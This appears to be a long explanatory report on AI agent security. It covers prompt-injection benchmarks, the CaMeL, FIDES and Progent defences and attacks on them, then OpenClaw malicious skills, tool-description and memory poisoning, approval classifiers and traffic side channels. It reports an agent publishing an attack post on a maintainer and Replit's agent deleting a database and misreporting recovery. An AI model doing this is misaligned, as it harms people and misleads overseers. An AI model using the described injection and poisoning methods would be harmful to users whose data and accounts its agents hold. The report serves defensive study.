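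The other figures below come from VentureBeat's coverage of the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 and The Decoder's coverage of the later system card for Opus 5. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the external benchmark.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, late 2025 | Browser, adaptive attacker | Many | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
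| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not comparable | 0% |

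The rows do not form a single trend. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding setting but failed most of the time in a graphical interface. The Gray Swan rows are comparable with one another and show a real fall, from 5.5% to 2.0% with the same number of attempts. Small differences between those rows mean little. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same model with different safeguards for areas such as biology and hacking, so the 0.2-point difference between them is probably noise.

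Opus 5's zero failures are impressive, but 129 scenarios are too few to support The Decoder's suggestion that the model may have solved injection in the browser. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent meets, zero failures would still be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. They are also not a random sample, because attackers will look for whatever the scenarios left out.

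Outside attackers help with this. Gray Swan has also run a large public competition on indirect injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote it up with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

OpenAI's figures show the same dependence on setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for attacks typed into a chat and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. The security company NeuralTrust highlights that Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, had a perfect robustness score of 1.000 on connectors, which are ready-made links to other services, but 0.910 on function calls, which agents use to act. GPT-6 Sol's 97.13% came a few months later.

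In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### One per cent, a hundred times

A 1% success rate per attempt becomes a large risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about 95% in 300. To keep the risk from 100 attempts below 5%, a developer would need to reduce the rate to about 0.05% per attempt.

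The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Real attacks break these assumptions in some ways that make the formula's result too high and others that make it too low.

The effect of repeated attempts depends on how vulnerability is spread across targets. With an average success rate of 1%, a hundred independent attempts would break about 63% of tasks if every task were equally vulnerable. But if one task in a hundred always failed and the others never did, a hundred attempts would still break only 1%. For a given average, differences between targets can only lower the total. Opus 4.6 shows the same pattern as the Opus 4.5 figures given earlier. Starting from a 17.8% success rate, independent attempts on equally vulnerable targets would have passed 78.6% by the eighth try, but the actual attacker needed 200 attempts to reach that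 rate. About a fifth of the targets remained unbroken.

Learning between attempts has the opposite effect. AutoDojo's attacker uses the results of its first nine injections to write the tenth, so a later attempt can be much more likely to succeed than the first. A single-attempt success rate from a static test then understates the danger, even after someone applies the formula.

Users' risks are also correlated. If a thousand people's agents run the same model with the same safeguards and read the same hostile page, an injection that works on one will probably work on many. The provider may therefore see no successful attacks for weeks and then hundreds in an afternoon.

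An attacker can subscribe to the same browser agent, test injections on it privately until one works, and only then publish the page. The victim's agent reads the injection only once, but the relevant figure is the success rate over repeated attempts, because the attacker's tests count as attempts too. For Opus 4.6 with its safeguards on, that would be closer to 57.1% than to any single-attempt rate. The provider can monitor the attacker's account for failed tests, unless the attacker practises on a different product and the injection happens to transfer.

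## CaMeL: limiting what an agent can do when its model is fooled

Training and filters make a browser agent less likely to follow hidden instructions. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is designed on the assumption that some will still get through, and uses ordinary software to limit what the agent can then do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an agent between two language models, one that plans the work and one that reads untrusted text.

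### Two models and an interpreter

The privileged model reads the user's request and a description of the available tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order, and what to do with the results. The model never sees an email, a file or a web page, so an injection in one of them cannot reach it.

The quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. The program calls it like a function, for example to extract a client's name from an email, and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model doesn't see that answer either.

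An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call.

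The tags are necessary because splitting the models protects only the plan. An injection can still make the quarantined model return a false answer, which the program will use as an argument in a tool call.

Tracking data in this way is called information-flow control, and computer scientists have worked on it since the 1970s. It differs from the role tags and warning labels described earlier, which work only if the model follows them. Such labels can still have a large effect. Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, found that strongly worded "untrusted" labels on messages between agents cut the share of attacks that models failed to refuse by 56 to 61 percentage points. CaMeL's interpreter, however, checks its tags with code, so no wording in an email can make it skip the check.

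### Sending a document to an address in the notes

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the budget to the address in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes    = find_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_quarantined("Where should the budget go?", notes, EmailAddress)
document = find_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

At the meeting a colleague, Bob, asked for the budget, and his address is in the notes. But the notes are a shared file, and someone has since added a line saying that the budget should go to an address outside the company. The quarantined model believes the line and returns the outside address. The interpreter now holds these values:

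| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | Everyone at the meeting |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| `document` | The user's own file | The user, Bob and Carol |

The program has not changed, because the quarantined model cannot add steps to it. When the interpreter reaches the last line, it runs the policy for sending email. If that policy requires every recipient to be allowed to read the attachment, the outside address fails the check and the interpreter doesn't send the email. The interpreter can also ask the user to approve an exception. If the notes had given Bob's address instead, it would have passed the same check.

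Without the policy, the interpreter would follow the program exactly and send the budget to a stranger. A stricter policy that required the recipient's address to come from the user would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate request, because the user never typed an address. If the attacker had written Carol's address in the notes, the first policy would have let the email through, because Carol is allowed to read the budget. The budget would have stayed inside the company but gone to the wrong colleague.

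### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can follow only a plan that depends solely on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains branches, untrusted data may determine which one runs, but it cannot add a branch. CaMeL also guarantees that the interpreter applies the developer's policies to every tool call. Neither guarantee requires the quarantined model to resist prompt injection.

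Both rest on assumptions about what to trust. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) lists the user, the planning model and the tools' code as trusted in this family of defences. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model treats it as the user's own words.

CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the text it returns is true. An email can make the quarantined model write a false summary, and if the user acts on it, the attacker has succeeded without a forbidden tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues explicitly exclude this harm, according to Narisetty and colleagues, who expect it to matter more as people act on more text from agents.

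Someone has to decide who may read each file and which sources to trust, and the interpreter will enforce the resulting policies and tags even if they are wrong. CaMeL also checks policies only when the program calls a tool, so a task can run for an hour and then fail at its last step. CaMeLoT, an extension, turns the program into a formal model and checks it before any tool runs. It can also enforce rules about a whole task, such as a rule that any incident ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed.

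Side channels also remain. Suppose a program loads a public web page once for every overdue invoice in a private folder. The request contains no private value, so it passes a check on its arguments, but the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are overdue. An attacker might also cause an error that stops the program only when a private file contains a certain word, then watch whether the next visit arrives. Debenedetti and colleagues built a working leak of each kind against their own system, one through an indirect dependency and one through an error.

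The last gap concerns requests whose plan depends on the content of the data. The privileged model can plan for a foreseeable choice, such as adding a calendar entry if an email proposes a meeting. But it can't write a program for "do what this email asks", because it has no access to the email's contents.

Such requests are more common in some kinds of work than in others. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) sorted the 97 user tasks in the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo. Their percentages work out to 26 tasks that an agent can complete without any model reading untrusted text, 51 that need a quarantined model to read some, and 20 in which the right sequence of actions depends on the data. Sixteen of those 20 are in the banking and Slack groups, where users often ask an agent to pay a bill or follow instructions in a file.

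### Results and costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time with no defence and 0.2% of the time when every agent ran CaMeL. Two older models account for most of the undefended average, with attacks succeeding 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without a defence, 1.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps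 because it associated the benchmark with attacks, so its result is hard to interpret.

Testing the best models against a fixed set of attacks can therefore no longer show much benefit from CaMeL. The reason to use CaMeL with these models is its guarantee, which also covers injections that nobody has written yet.

Agents still complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, though the loss has shrunk as models have improved. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, so developers must document the format of every output in advance.

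All the attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in this test crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an injection. The coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request, including the injection, as the user's instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

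Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules, but together they leaked the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, running CaMeL separately in each agent cannot preserve control-flow integrity for the group if any tool returns untrusted data. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents by separate routes, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. With this fix, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but AssetOpsBench completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average. The tests used no policies, so they measured only how well the plan was protected. They were also not fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this study.

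### FIDES: labels in an ordinary agent loop

The planner in Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) chooses one tool call at a time, as most agents do. It can therefore react to the results of earlier calls, and it doesn't need a complete program at the start.

Each piece of data has one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another listing who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any input is, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Caz may read one file and Ben, Caz and Dev another, only Ben and Caz may read a summary of both.

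The planner's context window also has a label. Once a stranger's email enters the window, every later decision counts as untrusted, and the policies stop the agent from doing anything important. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planner sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

If the planner needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries a single bit, so an attacker may be able to flip the answer but cannot fit an instruction into it. A policy can therefore accept a yes or no from untrusted text where it would reject a free-form sentence.

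FIDES has two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it. *Flowsh* (2026) brings the same kind of control to a command shell for agents. It explains that if a developer requires at least one policy to be met instead of both, data can reach someone outside the permitted readers, but only when no attacker could have influenced the decision. This lets a user deliberately share a private file with someone new.

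On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The labels made that last result easier to achieve, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it. No attack could therefore arrive through a wrongly trusted field. A company labelling its own data doesn't have a list of the fields that attacks will use. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

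The checks stopped agents from completing many tasks. Averaged over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. Many of the failures were intended, since the policies are supposed to block actions such as a payment that a file told the agent to make. Others occurred because GPT-4o mixed up variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same checks grew from 8 points to 16. The tested version left out the restricted answers, which might have allowed FIDES to complete some of the tasks that depend on data.

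### Progent: rules on each tool call

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead puts a check between an existing agent and its tools. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as a rule that allows Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Writing rules for every possible request would be impractical, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers information. Because that model reads untrusted text and can be fooled, Progent checks each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic. A change takes effect automatically only if the new rules allow no tool call that the old ones didn't, and any other change needs approval.

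In tests with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on task completion. Those tests simulated a careless user who approved every proposed expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion, attack success fell to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would not have had much to review.

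Progent doesn't record where an argument came from, which matters in the budget example. The user never named an address, so the first policy might allow email to anyone. The drafting model then reads the altered notes and proposes to allow email only to the outside address. This narrows the policy, so it takes effect automatically. If the first policy had instead allowed no email at all, a person would be asked to approve the address and would have to notice that it was wrong. In either case, CaMeL's interpreter would compare the recipient with the budget's permitted readers.

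Progent has the advantage of being easy to add. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. In OpenHands, a user only has to redirect some connections through Progent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each. Because the tasks and attacks still came from AgentDojo, these tests show that Progent fits into real products but are weaker evidence of how well its rules would work in a company's daily operations.

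### An adaptive attack on Progent

Narisetty and colleagues warn that the main results for all these systems come from static benchmarks, as did the early results for the trained and filtering defences that later failed against adaptive attackers. In June 2026 they reported an adaptive test of Progent on three of AgentDojo's four task groups, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent.

Their attack targeted the model that drafts Progent's rules, which is the part of Progent that text can fool. It presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to get the drafting model to add it to the policy.

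| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced mean attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack succeeded even less often, at 2.6%, although it was designed to beat the defence. This is probably because the milder wording meant to reassure the drafting model also made the agent less likely to obey. Narisetty and colleagues accept that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

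The percentages are based on small numbers. Over three runs of the banking tasks, the standard attack succeeded in 4 of 216 attempts and the adaptive attack in 8 of 216. All three runs used the same tasks, so their close agreement shows that the test is repeatable, but not that other tasks would give the same result. The workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison because the small model ignored every injection in them, even without a defence.

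The test also covered only one hand-written attack. The researchers did not use a model's internal values to optimise the wording, or try to do harm using only tools that the policy already allowed. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this type, but they are frank about the limits.

Two other results support the same conclusion. Shi and colleagues' own adaptive attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, and the attacks in AutoDojo, the adaptive benchmark described earlier, did not get past Progent either. Rules enforced by code are probably harder to beat than a classifier, because better wording alone cannot change what they allow. None of these tests shows how Progent would hold up against a well-resourced attacker.

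On the small model, the agent also completed fewer tasks under the standard attack with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%), and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

### Agents that work on a screen

When CaMeL protects an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, the main remaining weakness is harm done through permitted actions, which the Progent test left out. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every step, but CaMeL does not allow its planner to see the screen at all.

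Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, got around this by having the planner write a program with branches for everything it might encounter. The program repeatedly asks a quarantined model what is on the screen, checks the answer against an expectation, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and takes the matching branch. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

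The approach kept up to 57% of an undefended agent's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. That figure comes from 109 tasks that an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, and counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the protected agent completed 28% of them. The CaMeL version multiplied token use by 1.88. A version based on FIDES multiplied it by 29.6 because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

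An attacker could not use an injection to add actions to the plan, but could choose among those already in it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie banner. The plan already contained a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

CaMeL would normally handle this with a policy, but policies work only when an action's meaning is clear. A policy can cover "send this file to this address", but "click at this point" could dismiss a banner or approve a payment. The researchers therefore left policies out and tried two other checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one asking a second model to confirm the click. Some of the fake banners got past the code comparison. The second model had trouble telling fake banners from real ones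 without also blocking legitimate clicks, and it also missed an advertisement with subtly altered pixels.

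## OpenClaw: a personal agent with add-ons, memory and broad permissions

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that runs continuously, whereas most of the agents described so far start when a user asks for something and stop when they finish. It spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and by May about 373,000 GitHub users had starred it. People install it on their own computer or a server and message it as they would a human assistant.

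OpenClaw's core is the gateway, a process that runs continuously. Messages reach the gateway through channels such as Slack and email, and scheduled tasks can start the agent without a message. The agent's memory is a set of plain text files that the gateway reloads whenever it starts. One of them, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and the agent may edit it. Users add abilities by installing skills from a public registry called ClawHub. Skills are written instructions, often with scripts. Plugins are code that runs inside the gateway. All these parts can work with the user's files, passwords and logged-in accounts.

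Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compare agents like OpenClaw to early personal computers, which could run anyone's software before they had strong isolation between programs. They count more than 130 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw from 2026 alone.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By February 16, the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, although their share had fallen from 12% to about 8%.

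Most of these skills relied on deceiving the user rather than the model. Their professional-looking documentation told the user to first install another program, which stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Among the exceptions, two skills for prediction markets did what they advertised, but their search function also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

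Other counts differ. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, cites Bitdefender's estimate that 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. Niu and colleagues count more than 1,184, while *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a November report from Acronis. The companies looked at different skills at different times, so adding these figures together would be misleading. They also sell security products, and Koi's post promotes its own scanner. But Koi published the name of every skill it flagged, so others can check its findings.

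A malicious skill is worse than an ordinary malicious download because, as Unit 42 explains, the skill has the agent's full authority. It can act through accounts the user has already logged in to.

Vetting skills before installation helps, but a skill can change afterwards. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned AI skills and later added credential-stealing code. One family reached 1.7 million downloads, though not every download necessarily led to a victim. Version pinning blocks this route because the agent keeps running the exact version that was reviewed until someone reviews a new one. However, security fixes also have to wait for review.

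Malicious plugins can evade the model's checks because their code runs without passing through the model. Niu and colleagues ran 406 attack tasks on working copies of OpenClaw and two variants, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models and fake credentials. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was in use. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it doesn't load plugins that come bundled with skills, so its users lose that feature.

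A stronger model can do worse. In eight of 20 NemoClaw tasks where a skill included a harmful script, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the script and GPT-5.4 declined. Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to Opus following the user's instructions more closely, since the user had asked for the script.

### Tool descriptions as a way in

Agents also get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and outside services. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of its tools with a description of each, and the agent's software puts those descriptions in the context window to show the model which tools it can call. The model therefore reads text from the server's author before it uses any of the tools.

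In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including a login key, and pass the contents to the tool in an extra field. The coding assistant Cursor asked the user for approval and then followed the instructions. The approval box did not show the full input, so the request looked like simple addition.

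Invariant Labs also showed that the poisoned tool's description can change how the model uses a different, trusted tool, even if the poisoned tool never runs. For example, the description can redirect the emails that the trusted tool sends. A server can also show the user a harmless description, then replace it after the user approves the connection.

The defence is to treat a description as part of the software. The approval screen should show the full description and all the data in each call. The agent's software can also store a fingerprint of the description and ask for approval again if that changes. Users can keep unfamiliar servers out of sessions that have access to email or private files. CaMeL gives little protection against this attack unless someone vets the descriptions, because its planning model treats them as trusted text.

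Skills have the same weakness. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* warns that hidden instructions in a skill's description can enter the assistant's memory and remain there after the session ends.

### Memory poisoning

An ordinary prompt injection has to work while the hostile text is in the context window. In memory poisoning, the agent reads a hostile email or runs a malicious skill in one session and stores a false fact or rule in its memory. The harm comes later, when the user makes an innocent request and the agent loads that memory. For example, an email could plant new bank details for a regular supplier. The entry looks like any other note, and the agent may use it to pay an invoice weeks after reading the email.

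Niu and colleagues planted text, restarted the gateway and started a harmless new conversation to see whether the text still had an effect. On OpenClaw, attacks on memory and stored settings succeeded 76.7% of the time with GPT-5.4 and 10.0% with Claude Opus 4.6.

SeClaw audits memory and can restore an earlier snapshot, but averaged over the five models, these features lowered the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. SeClaw did better against changes to the agent's settings, mainly because it has fewer settings to tamper with. With Opus 4.6, attacks on memory and settings together succeeded more often on SeClaw (31.7%) than on plain OpenClaw, so a defence that helps one model may not help another.

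Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, had more success with a system that analyses failed defences and rewrites them automatically. On test cases it had not learned from, the system cut attack success to 6.7% for poisoned memory and 10.2% for poisoned skills. Hand-written defences let through between 13% and 66% of attacks across the four kinds in the study. The 6.7% and 10.2% figures cover only fixed attacks, because the adaptive attacks came only through the user's own messages.

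*ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes dividing an agent's memory into zones. OpenClaw's plain text files let a person read what the agent has stored, but someone skimming them would probably leave the supplier's bank details in place. A review would work better if every entry recorded where it came from and which session added it. The user could then delete everything that came from one email.

### Exposed gateways and borrowed credentials

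OpenClaw's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per gateway and warns that the gateway does not isolate hostile users from one another. Anyone who gains the operator's access controls the whole agent. At the end of January 2026, Censys, a company that scans the internet, counted more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the public internet. A gateway can require a secret token, so these installations were not necessarily open to anyone who found them, but a private assistant rarely needs to be publicly reachable.

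The guidance recommends separate gateways and credentials for people who don't trust one another, ideally on separate machines or operating-system accounts. The same reasoning applies to a user and their agent. An agent with its own email account and access to a calendar the user has shared can arrange meetings without the user's password. Logs then show which actions the agent took, and the user can shut off the agent's access without losing their own.

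Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen credentials file. If the weather skill had found a token that expired after an hour, the attacker would have had at most an hour to use it. Malware still running on the machine could steal the next token, so short lifetimes work best when the agent is also isolated from the host.

Partial isolation may do very little to stop attacks, because it does not protect credentials kept inside the isolated environment. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the tools under different user accounts. In Niu and colleagues' tests, its average attack success rate was still 51.7%, compared with 53.5% for OpenClaw.

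### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that the maintainers had set this task aside to help beginners learn. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. It later posted an apology but left the attack online. Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent.

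According to The Decoder, the agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The agent ran scheduled tasks to check replies and write its blog, and when it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. Its SOUL.md file contained the description "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down. The file seems to mix lines written by a person with lines written by the agent, and the operator could not say when certain lines had appeared.

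*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as a real-world warning sign of agents acting against people. The evidence that the agent acted alone is decent but incomplete. Shambaugh puts the probability that it did at 75%, with 20% for an operator who directed or approved the attack and 5% for a human pretending to be an agent. The agent worked for 59 hours with little pause, and researched and wrote faster than a person could. But the operator's account can't be verified, and no outsider has seen the agent's full logs.

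The operator had used two of the controls recommended above, a sandboxed virtual machine and separate accounts for the agent. These protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh, because the harm came from a public post that the agent had permission to publish. The separate identity made matters worse because nobody could trace it to a person. An agent's account needs a responsible person whom others can reach.

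It also needs someone willing to stop it. The operator could have shut the machine down at any time, but left the agent running for six days after the post. The risk that an operator won't act is a reason to let the platform suspend an agent too.

### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

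Filters for hostile text would not have helped here because there was no hostile text. The separation Replit introduced is more dependable than another instruction to the agent. Backups are the second line of defence. They worked for Lemkin, but they were less reassuring because his only guide to them was the agent that had caused the damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar incidents inside the company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted branches of shared code after misreading a request, and in another case uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. A team can usually restore a deleted branch, but once a token has leaked, the most it can do is revoke the token before somebody uses it.

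### Approval by people and by classifiers

Claude Code used to ask the user before almost every command or file change, though impatient users could turn the questions off. In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a third option, in which classifiers decide which actions to allow. Anthropic began making it the default in August.

Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files or editing within the project, without review. A classifier reviews all other actions, including shell commands, before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and injected text in a web page doesn't reach the classifier directly. A separate filter scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

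The review has two stages. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass uses written reasoning to re-examine whatever the first flagged. The second stage cut false alarms on real traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

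Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one approval request in each session with an obviously dangerous command, and they also ran the classifier on the same commands.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Planted commands | 86.4% | Not reported |
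| Auto mode | Same planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data thefts | 5.7% | – |
| Auto mode | Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% |

The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session, but only 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer with a live database at stake. Anthropic also has a product to promote. Still, its users approve 97% of ordinary requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so people evidently can review an agent's work when there is something substantial to review.

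The 17% figure is uncertain because it comes from 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic concedes that auto mode may be worse for someone who actually checks every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. A false alarm does much less harm than a miss. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software returns the decisions to the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

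Neither a person nor the classifier can judge a command well if its effects are hidden. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete anything. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, and harm occurred in 62.7% of them. The tests used a small OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so the figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own setup.

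Their alternative, Caper, takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the command there with the network off, and passes the changes to a second model for review. If that model rejects the changes, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. Replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper blocked 2.0% of matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. On a broader set of tasks, the reduction in harm was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

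Caper can undo changes only inside its container, so actions such as sending an email or making a payment need approval first. Wu and colleagues also did not test it against an attacker who knows about the trial run and writes a tool that does nothing harmful until the run ends.

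## Whisper Leak: what a running model reveals through traffic, timing and cost

*Whisper Leak*, by the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025), showed that someone who can only watch the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot can often tell whether the conversation is about a chosen subject. The watcher could be an internet provider, a government or somebody on the same café Wi-Fi. Unlike most of the attacks described so far, this one doesn't require getting text or code into the system.

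### Packet sizes and pauses

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending one or a few tokens at a time as the model produces them. TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, hides the text in each packet but not the text's length, because encryption adds only a constant number of bytes. A packet carrying "unfortunately" is therefore larger than one carrying "no". The pauses between packets also vary with how long the model takes to produce each token, and anyone who can observe the traffic can measure both packet sizes and pauses without breaking TLS.

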